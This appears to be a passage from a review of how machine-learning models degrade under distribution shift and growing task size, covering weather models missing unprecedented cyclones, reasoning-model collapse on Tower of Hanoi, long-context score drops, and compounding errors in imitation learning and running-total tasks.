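Without such a baseline, a weak model can look robust. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that predict where road users will go. One of its shifts removed the irrelevant road users from the scenes that had the most of them. The typical error of a crude predictor, which ignored the map and everyone else on the road, rose by only 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres. The typical error of Wayformer, a much better predictor, rose by 21%, from 2.4 to 2.9 metres.

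These comparisons don't show the shape of a degradation curve, because each model has only two scores. For example, the line would look the same whether the satellite models' accuracy fell a little every year or mostly in one year, when the images began to come from a different camera.

### Shifts that break the line

Miller and colleagues also found shifts that the line describes poorly, and they give a mathematical reason for some of them. Suppose the inputs of two classes form two round clouds, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. Then

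Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

With α at 0.7 and γ at 1, an accuracy of 99% falls to 94.8%, and 95% falls to 87.5%. The random movement barely affects accuracy when inputs consist of many numbers, because a random direction is then almost parallel to any particular decision boundary. An attacker, however, chooses the direction after seeing the model, so classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can have very different accuracy under attack.

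The formula can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Photographs vary far more in some directions than in others because neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, whereas independent pixel noise is equally strong in every direction. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that varied in the same directions as the photographs. Independent noise probably obscures fine details that vary little between photographs, and models differ in how much they rely on those details. If so, ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to performance under the kind of noise that produced the cliffs in handwritten digits.

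The largest scatter came from a medical task, detecting tumours in small images of tissue. The shifted images came from a hospital not in the training data, which stained and imaged tissue differently. Among models with an ordinary accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%.

This is an example of underspecification, where the training data allow several solutions that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently under shift. One network might rely on the shape of cells and another on a shade of stain that happened to accompany tumours in the training hospitals. Strong random changes to the training images, which make some of these shortcuts less useful, reduced the scatter considerably but didn't remove it. Pre-training on ImageNet didn't make ordinary accuracy a better predictor of accuracy under shift.

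Some of the scatter may come from the test set. Images from one hospital resemble each other, so a network that handles the local stain poorly can get many of them wrong together, and thousands of such images provide much less independent evidence than thousands of unrelated ones. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by building a test set from altered copies of a few images, the shifted scores became more scattered. This similarity is also a reason to expect abrupt failure at a new hospital, because similar images are likely to have similar failure thresholds.

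The relation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower shifted accuracy when the training data are noisy and include nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer. For example, a flexible model might learn the real pattern better than a simple one but also use irrelevant details to fit some wrong training labels. If those details vary little in ordinary data, the flexible model still scores higher there, but a shift that makes them vary more could reduce its accuracy more than the simple model's. The paper also found that shortcuts can have the same effect when models learn them instead of more complex features that would have worked better on the shifted data.

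### What moves a model off the line

More training data from the same source moves a model along the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy. Data from a different source can move it above the line, though it often doesn't. Miller and colleagues took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, satellite images or wildlife photographs. Both ordinary and shifted accuracy improved on all three tasks, but only the wildlife models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, possibly because ImageNet includes objects photographed from many angles. That variety would help with wildlife cameras in new positions but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. If that is right, diverse data help when they vary in the same way as the shift.

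Diverse training data is also a common explanation for CLIP's robustness, and it fits the model's weakness on noisy digits, described earlier. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that something else matters too. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models without training them on CIFAR-10 and found them slightly above the line. ImageNet classifiers used in the same way were further above it, although ImageNet is probably less diverse than CLIP's training data. Neither kind of model had learned the peculiarities of the CIFAR-10 training set, which help more on the original test images than on re-collected ones.

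Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 returned the ImageNet networks to the line relating test accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues also describe a concurrent study in which models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during fine-tuning. Adapting a general model to one hospital or factory may therefore raise its test score while reducing its advantage on shifted data.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

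For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed data from the training set themselves, so they knew what it lacked. Most comparisons on natural data can't establish this. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The study used FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather six hours ahead and then uses each forecast as the input for the next.

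Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) from their 1979 to 2015 training data. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly the storms of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. To check whether having less data alone affected the results, they made a second set of the same size that kept all the strong storms. Two more sets left out strong storms in only one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained 25 networks, five on each of these four sets and five on the full data.

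The test consisted of 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Networks trained with strong storms forecast them fairly well, though usually as somewhat too weak, and the smaller training set made little difference. Networks trained without any strong tropical storms consistently underestimated them. If the forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, these networks predicted some of the early strengthening, but the predicted pressure fell much more slowly near 988 hPa and barely went below 980. If the forecast began a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, they predicted weakening.

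Such a forecast gives no sign that anything is wrong. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran the five networks from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Every forecast had the storm weaken at first and stay above 980 hPa for five days, so a forecaster would have seen them all agree on a moderate hurricane instead of a devastating one. The classifiers that Kang and colleagues studied became less confident as their outputs drifted towards a constant guess, but these networks defaulted to ordinary weather, which looks as plausible as a correct forecast.

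The problem didn't show up in the usual scores either. The networks trained without strong storms predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others did. Those paths depend mainly on large-scale winds, which were not unusual.

Networks trained without strong tropical storms from one ocean region forecast that region's storms much better than networks trained without any strong tropical storms. They predicted that every test storm in the region would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. All the training data included mid-latitude storms with equally low pressures, but these didn't help the networks forecast tropical storms. Mid-latitude storms get their energy differently, and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure. Pressure alone is therefore a poor measure of how far an input lies from the training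 data, because a network may have trained on 960 hPa in only one kind of storm.

Some of the same researchers found another case of learning across regions in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026). In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the area's maximum in the training data. The AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. In the training data, similar storms had brought at least as much rain to other places. When the researchers fine-tuned GraphCast on data that capped the rain from those storms at 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, while its global accuracy barely changed.

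This is strong evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about storms in one place to storms in another. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate from smaller storms, because training on the altered data led it to predict no more than 30 mm for such storms. Removing the storms from the data and retraining, as in the cyclone study, would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

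### Gradual errors and missed warnings

Whether these weather models fail gradually depends on what one measures. Suppose a network never predicts a pressure below 980 hPa. Its error grows steadily as storms get stronger, from 5 hPa for a storm that reaches 975 hPa to 40 hPa for one that reaches 940 hPa. But if a warning requires a forecast below 970 hPa, the network misses every storm that should trigger one.

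Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for the month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. The errors of GraphCast and two other AI models grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft upper limit. A leading physics-based model did better on the records at nearly all forecast lengths, although most of the AI models beat it on ordinary days. The AI models tended to be wrong about the same events, so comparing them with each other would often give no warning of an error. Comparing them with a physics-based forecast seems more promising, since its errors grew much less with the margin.

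Models can underpredict extremes even when they have trained on similar events. GraphCast predicted 30 to 60 mm of rain for five storms that each brought more than 90 mm, although its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. The Dubai researchers attribute part of the underprediction to smoothing. Networks learn large-scale patterns more easily than small ones, and their training penalizes forecasting an intense burst of rain in slightly the wrong place more than forecasting a weaker, blurred one.

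Newer AI models forecast cyclones much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI model FGN predicted storm positions better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 2025 cyclones compared, though the peak winds it predicted were still too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on global weather data and detailed records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. It predicted wind strength better than a specialized physics-based hurricane model, and its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading global physics-based system. Much of the earlier weakness in wind forecasts therefore seems to have come from coarse training data. But neither study removed strong storms from training, so we don't know whether these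 models could predict a storm stronger than any in their training data.

### Consistency on easy questions

Language models can fail after very small changes to questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and compared their accuracy on a single try with how often they answered all four questions in a family correctly.

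The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they were right all four times in only 85.8% of families. The most consistent model was right all four times in 92.4% of families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get all four tries right in 88.5% of families (0.97⁴). If it always failed on the same 3% of families and never on the others, that figure would be 97%. The measured figure is much closer to 88.5%. The five best models also got at least one of four tries right in every family, so their errors were scattered across questions they could usually answer.

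For these models, a correct answer to one question doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a close variant, and no measure of severity distinguishes the two questions. The exact rates may differ in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. Failures were partly predictable from the type of question. Questions about visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less on these than on questions about text and symbols.

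## Language models on longer inputs and harder problems

Researchers can enlarge a puzzle one disk or block at a time, or a document one page at a time, and plot a language model's accuracy against size. This gives them a scale of severity, which the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* lacked. The resulting curves look like the degradation curves for noise and blur, but they should be interpreted differently.

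A longer or harder problem isn't necessarily out-of-distribution. People make more mistakes adding forty numbers than adding four, even if they have seen plenty of long lists, because each extra step is another chance to slip. The same can happen to a model. Long problems are often also rare in a model's training data, so a drop in accuracy at large sizes may come from the extra steps, from unfamiliarity or from both. Most of the tests below vary problem size on models whose training data is unknown, so they can't fully separate these causes.

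### Puzzles that grow step by step

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that can grow while the rules stay the same:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
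- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size. A simulator replayed the moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

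Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to near zero, at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks (31 moves) and almost never with eight (255 moves). Shojaee and colleagues also ran versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer without first writing out long reasoning. These did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. They fell behind on medium ones, and both kinds failed on the largest, so reasoning moved the collapse to larger puzzles but did not prevent it.

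The models wrote out more working as the puzzles grew, but less near the point of collapse, although most answers were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

The number of moves alone doesn't determine difficulty. River Crossing with three pairs needs only 11 moves, and Claude typically made its first error around the fourth. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, it often got about 100 moves right. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make this failure a case of distribution shift. But the puzzles also require different work, since a simple rule gives the next move in Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires checking who is left with whom on both banks and in the boat.

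### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a quick reply to the paper that Lawsen credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, argues that the collapse came from the design of the test. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not with 13 (about 82,000). River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so no model could have scored on those puzzles.

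Lawsen also cites a replication in which a model stopped listing moves and wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct, though there were too few trials to estimate accuracy precisely.

Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The main result still holds without them. Tower of Hanoi accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 1,300 to 2,600 tokens, and models mostly failed River Crossing at three pairs, which is solvable. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the token limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

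That could explain why the working got shorter. It doesn't explain the wrong moves well, because an answer that stopped early would contain only correct moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

The program test shows that the models could produce the right algorithm, but not that they could follow it for 32,767 steps without a mistake. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, accuracy didn't improve, which is what you would expect if the models already had the algorithm and went wrong in following it. They got the same result for Checker Jumping, but there the algorithm was a trial-and-error search, and following it might take far more work than writing down the answer.

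The evidence still shows that the reliability of early 2025 models dropped steeply when they had to write out every step of a long procedure. It doesn't support the broader claim of a fundamental barrier to reasoning, since people would also struggle to write out a thousand moves without an error and would sensibly write a program instead.

### How small errors produce a cliff

A steep drop doesn't require anything in the model to break down. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects an error. It finishes a puzzle of *L* moves with probability

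P(finish) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pᴸ*

For Tower of Hanoi, *L* = 2ⁿ − 1. The table gives the chance of finishing at three levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

With 99.9% accuracy per move, the model solves nearly every puzzle with five disks and hardly any with twelve. Its success rate appears to drop abruptly when plotted against the number of disks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Plotted against the number of moves, the success rate declines smoothly and exponentially, halving every 693 moves. As with the severity scales at the start, how abrupt the decline looks depends on the horizontal axis.

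The formula also predicts the width of the cliff. The chance of finishing falls from 90% to 10% when the number of moves grows by a factor of ln(0.1)/ln(0.9), or about 22, which takes about 4.5 extra disks whatever the value of *p*. A model that made a tenth as many errors would still show a cliff of almost the same shape, but at a size larger by log₂(10), or about 3.3 disks.

Claude's accuracy fell too abruptly for this account to explain. If it solved 95% of the puzzles with five disks, it would have solved 66% of those with eight at a constant error rate per move, but it solved almost none. Its first error came around move 50 on average, which implies an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate it would have finished only 53% of the puzzles with five disks, so it must have made more errors per move in larger puzzles. The first error even tended to come earlier with 12 disks (before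 move 50) than with ten (around move 100). This could be due to unfamiliarity or to the shorter working.

DeepSeek-R1's last drop needs no such explanation. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks and essentially none with nine. With a constant error rate, it would solve about 3% of the puzzles with nine disks, and 25 attempts would all fail about four times in ten. Because the sample is small, the true success rate for eight disks could be anywhere from under 10% to nearly 40%.

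Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Language models normally draw each token at random according to its probability, so an unlucky draw could spoil a long answer. With the randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not the accumulation of errors, because a model can also make mistakes when it always picks the most probable token. Any drop in accuracy in this test was also bound to be abrupt, because there is only one Tower of Hanoi puzzle of each size. A model without randomness should give the same answer every time, so its accuracy at each size can only be about 0% or 100%.

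### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used a similar calculation to explain other researchers' reports that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, appeared abruptly once language models reached a certain size. They argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time scores about 11% on ten-digit answers. Raising its accuracy per digit to 90%, 95% and 99% raises the score to about 35%, 60% and 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly with size.

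All-or-nothing scoring, such as failing a whole puzzle for one illegal move, can also make a gradual decline look abrupt. But partial credit wouldn't remove every sharp drop. If we score Claude by the share of the solution it completed before its first error, its score still falls from nearly 100% with five disks to between 15% and 20% in typical failures with eight.

The all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. A transcript with one wrong word is still useful, but a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person. People relying on a model need a score that reflects the consequences of an error, even if that score drops abruptly. The smoother score is still worth tracking, because it can reveal that the model is becoming less reliable while nearly all its complete answers are still right.

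### Gradual and sudden declines across tasks

Tower of Hanoi is a poor guide to other problems because its solutions grow unusually quickly. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 language models on 44 kinds of task, using newly generated problems whose answers the models couldn't have memorized. It left out problems whose solutions were too long for a model to write, which largely avoids Lawsen's objection about output limits. For example, a model limited to 32,000 tokens of output was given at most eight disks in Tower of Hanoi.

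Srivastava and colleagues describe the general pattern as one of sharp cliffs, but their results are more varied than that:

| Task | What happened as problems grew |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic and sorting | Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line |
| Sudoku | 80% to 90% on 4×4 grids, below 10% on 9×9 grids |
| Tower of Hanoi | Most open models did well with 3 to 5 disks and failed with 6 or more |
| Graph colouring | GPT-OSS fell from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40 |
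| Cryptarithmetic | GPT-OSS rose from 78.0% to 90.4% with longer words |

They also found a threshold in N-Queens, where the solver must place *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard so that none attacks another. Graph colouring means colouring connected points so that no two neighbours match. In cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum, a longer problem isn't always harder, because longer words may help by adding constraints that rule out wrong digits.

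Accumulating errors can produce the straight lines as well as some of the cliffs. The arithmetic problems used lists of 8 to 64 numbers. If each number adds one step and a model gets 99.9% of steps right, its accuracy falls almost in a straight line from 99.2% to 93.8% over that range. The same error rate produces a cliff in Tower of Hanoi because the number of steps doubles with each disk. Whether accuracy seems to decline gracefully therefore depends partly on how many steps each extra number or disk adds.

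The larger number of blanks does not seem to fully explain the drop in Sudoku accuracy. Suppose a model solves 85% of 4×4 grids with eight blanks. If it filled each blank just as reliably in a 9×9 grid with 40 blanks, it would solve about 44% (0.85⁵), but the models solved fewer than 10%. Each blank in a 9×9 grid is probably harder to fill, because there are nine possible digits instead of four and one wrong digit can mislead the solver about many others. These two figures also don't show whether accuracy falls gradually or abruptly between the two grid sizes.

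Reasoning again delayed failure. In Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, ordinary models typically went wrong at move 23 of 127 and reasoning models at move 89. Removing tools that run code lowered overall accuracy by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. A system that can write and run a program doesn't have to carry out every step itself, so its curve may look quite different from the model's alone.

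### Newer models on the same kinds of puzzle

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles and then fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that differed between kinds of puzzle. Doing better on one family of puzzles didn't carry over to others.

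Utsho and colleagues expect gradual decline from a model that genuinely reasons and abrupt decline from one that relies on shallow patterns. The Tower of Hanoi calculation, whose formula they also give, undermines this test. A model that follows the right procedure but slips once per thousand moves still declines abruptly when its performance is plotted against the number of disks. Where and how a model goes wrong, such as whether its error rate per move rises with the size of the puzzle, is more informative than the steepness of the curve.

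Their definition of a collapse threshold is also too generous. They place it at the size where accuracy falls fastest:

threshold = the size *λ* at which |d accuracy / d*λ*| is largest

Even a very gentle decline has such a point, unless it is a straight line. To establish a cliff, one would also have to show that most of the loss occurs close to that point.

The drops are still real for someone using the models. But a threshold measured on one model is a poor guide to where its successors will fail, because with fewer errors per step, the drop comes at larger problems. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 71.7% of the hardest group of tasks in *BeyondBench*, compared with 27.2% for the older Llama 3.3 70B.

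### Longer documents

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the performance of 26 models changes within and beyond this limit, using eight input lengths that doubled from 8K (about 8,000 tokens) to 1M (about a million). The tasks included finding particular passages, combining scattered facts, learning from labelled examples, understanding code and recalling long conversations.

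Up to 128K, most models lost a similar number of points each time the length doubled, so the drop from 8K to 16K was about as large as the drop from 64K to 128K, a step that adds eight times as much text. Beyond 128K, some models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, continued to decline gradually, losing 5 to 15 points out of 100 by 1M. Others fell faster. GLM-4.7 dropped from 30.1 at 128K to 7.0 at 256K, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 66.4 to 54.4.

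Some of these sharp drops reflect hard limits on how much text a model can take in. When an input was too long for a model's context window, the test cut out the middle, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore mix real weakness with the effect of missing text. GLM-4.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have windows of about 200,000 tokens, so they could receive only about three quarters of the text at 256K tokens and less than a fifth at 1M. DeepSeek V3.2, whose window Utsho and colleagues give as 163,840 tokens, could receive about a sixth of the longest inputs.

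Losing a quarter of the text could lower GLM-4.7's score by three quarters because some of the tasks give credit only if the model finds every relevant passage. A single missing passage can then make the whole answer wrong.

Overflow would also explain why the losses were so uneven. When the tests were extended from 128K to 1M, GLM-5 lost 80.6% of its score on document questions but nothing on learning from labelled examples. A model can't answer a document question if the passage containing the answer has been cut, but losing half of a long list of similar examples may do little harm.

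Performance also falls on long inputs that fit within a model's context window. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a window of just over a million tokens, but its average score for finding, combining and tracing information fell from 80.4 over lengths up to 128K tokens to 58.4 over lengths up to 1M. The window size is therefore an upper limit on how much text a model can use well. It is still useful to operators because it is one of the few failure thresholds that developers publish in advance and that a program can check by counting tokens.

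As with noise, the choice of input length affects how models rank. GPT-5.2 ranked fourth over lengths up to 128K and eighth over lengths up to 1M. Its score for finding passages dropped from 88.2 to 47.3, but it remained almost perfect at learning from examples.

### Invented answers in long documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) avoided the overflow problem by testing models only at lengths they natively support. Roig generated documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer or was known to have none. The study covered 35 models at 32K tokens, 26 at 128K and 11 at 200K.

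Here too, accuracy fell on inputs that fit within the models' context windows. GLM 4.5 answered 97.0% of questions correctly at 32K tokens and 87.3% at 128K. Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 89.8% at 32K to 71.1% at 200K. Three input lengths are too few to show whether the decline was steady.

Some of the questions were about people or things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. The best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time at 32K. The lowest rate was nearly three times as high at 128K, and every model tested at 200K exceeded 10%. The set of models differed between lengths, so part of the rise may come from which ones could handle the longer inputs. Even so, the answers themselves would give a reader little warning, since invented details look like real ones.

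### A reported collapse at half the window

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 reading questions. Its performance was stable up to 40% of its 128K-token context window. Between 40% and 50%, its score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) fell from 0.556 to 0.302, and it stayed low for longer texts. They advise users to keep inputs below 40% of the maximum.

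Five methods of locating the drop gave a threshold of about 43% of the window, but four of them searched for peaks only between 30% and 60%, so their agreement adds little evidence. Wang and colleagues also left each text at its natural length, which avoided damaging the texts by cutting or padding them. As a result, the longer inputs were different stories with different questions, taken from a different collection than the short ones.

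The 128K window may not be the right one to measure this model against. Roig tested five other Qwen 2.5 models only at 32K because they don't natively support 128K. If Qwen2.5-7B is similar, the drop occurred well outside its native range, at lengths it reaches only with a technique for extending the window. The drop may be real, but it doesn't support a general rule. In *ATLAS*, several models with much larger windows declined gradually through 512K, about half of a million-token window.

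### Separating unfamiliar from difficult

To tell whether a model failed because an input was unfamiliar or because it was difficult, researchers need to know exactly what the model trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage? A Data Distribution Lens* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues therefore trained small language models from scratch. The models learned to transform short strings of letters, for example by replacing each letter with one further along the alphabet or by rotating the order of the letters. They also learned to write out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving the result.

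Zhao and colleagues then moved the test away from the training data. They changed the task by combining the operations in new ways, the length of the string or of the chain of steps, and the format by adding, removing or replacing parts of the prompt. The models were almost perfect on familiar problems but almost never completely right on unfamiliar combinations of operations. Even then, the steps they wrote out often looked orderly. Scores that give partial credit fell less abruptly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict.

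The length test is the most useful for telling whether models fail because inputs are harder or because they are unfamiliar. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of both three and five letters. Extra difficulty could explain the failures on five letters but not on three, because shorter strings take less work. The models had learned a procedure that worked only for the length they were trained on.

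A little further training on the new kind of problem restored accuracy. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as widening the range of familiar problems rather than teaching a general method. Training on faintly noisy digits helped the pre-trained image classifier similarly.

These small models trained only on four-letter strings, so they had no examples showing that length can vary, whereas the large language models in the puzzle tests trained on problems of many lengths. The experiment shows that unfamiliarity alone can make step-by-step working fail abruptly. It is still unclear how much unfamiliarity contributed to Claude's failure with eight disks, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many such puzzles Claude trained on.

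## Errors that accumulate over many steps

A system that works in many steps partly creates its own inputs. When a network steers a car, each turn of the wheel changes what the camera shows next, and a language model working through a long task reads its own earlier answers. A mistake can therefore move later inputs away from the training data even if nothing else changes. Suppose a network learned from recordings of a driver who always kept to the middle of the lane. A small steering error brings the car near the edge of the road, and the recordings contain no views from there. The network is more likely to err again in that position, and the next error may take the car off the road.

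### Learning from an expert

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the gap in total performance between the network and the expert can grow with the square of the number of steps.

The argument is short. Let a task have *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let the network err with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would also reach. Until its first mistake, the network meets the same situations as the expert and pays the same cost. The chance of at least one mistake in the first *t* steps is at most *t*ε. After a mistake, the worst outcome is an extra cost of 1 at every step. The expected extra cost at step *t* is therefore at most *t*ε, and adding up the steps gives

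extra cost ≤ ε + 2ε + … + *T*ε = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2 ≤ *T*²ε

If mistakes didn't feed back, each step would add only ε, for a total of *T*ε. Here are the expected numbers of mistakes with ε = 0.001:

| Steps | No feedback | Every step wrong after the first mistake | Upper limit, *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of mistakes by ten if the network's outputs don't affect its later inputs, and by about 90 if they do. With this feedback, the total variation distance between the network's inputs and the expert's can grow by ε at every step, so the system can move further from its training data the longer it runs.

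Quadratic growth is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems reach this rate, but they also give a condition that avoids it. Suppose the network errs with probability ε in the situations that it reaches itself, and that any one mistake would add at most *u* to the total cost if an expert took over right after it. A run in which the expert takes over after step *t* differs from one with the handover a step earlier only in who acts at step *t*. The later handover therefore adds at most *u* times the probability of a mistake at that step. Summed over all *T* steps, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε.

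If an expert could steer back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, *u* is small and the cost grows in proportion to *T*. If the car has gone over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the cost again grows with the square of *T*.

To get a low error rate in the network's own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a network on the expert's recordings. The network then performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action. DAgger adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new network on all of them, and repeats the process. In the driving example, the training data would soon include views from the edge of the road, along with the correct way to steer back. The method did better than earlier ones at driving in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.*

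After enough rounds, DAgger guarantees that at least one of the networks has an extra cost of at most *uT*ε plus a constant. But ε now means the lowest average error that a single network could achieve over all the situations collected, which may be higher than its error on the expert's situations alone. DAgger also needs an expert who can label thousands of unusual situations, and it can't teach a network to recover from an irreversible mistake.

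### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar feedback in language models. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only needed to carry out the steps.

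As in the Tower of Hanoi calculation, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake completes *H* steps with probability *pᴴ*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* gives the horizon, the longest task that the model can complete at that rate:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that an improvement of less than one percentage point looks small on a test of single steps, even though it can make the longest manageable task ten times longer.

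The models did much worse than the formula would predict from the accuracy of their first answers. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier wrong totals didn't cause the decline.

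Accuracy could have declined because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which shows an effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, so size had largely removed the effect of length. Errors in the history still made them less accurate.

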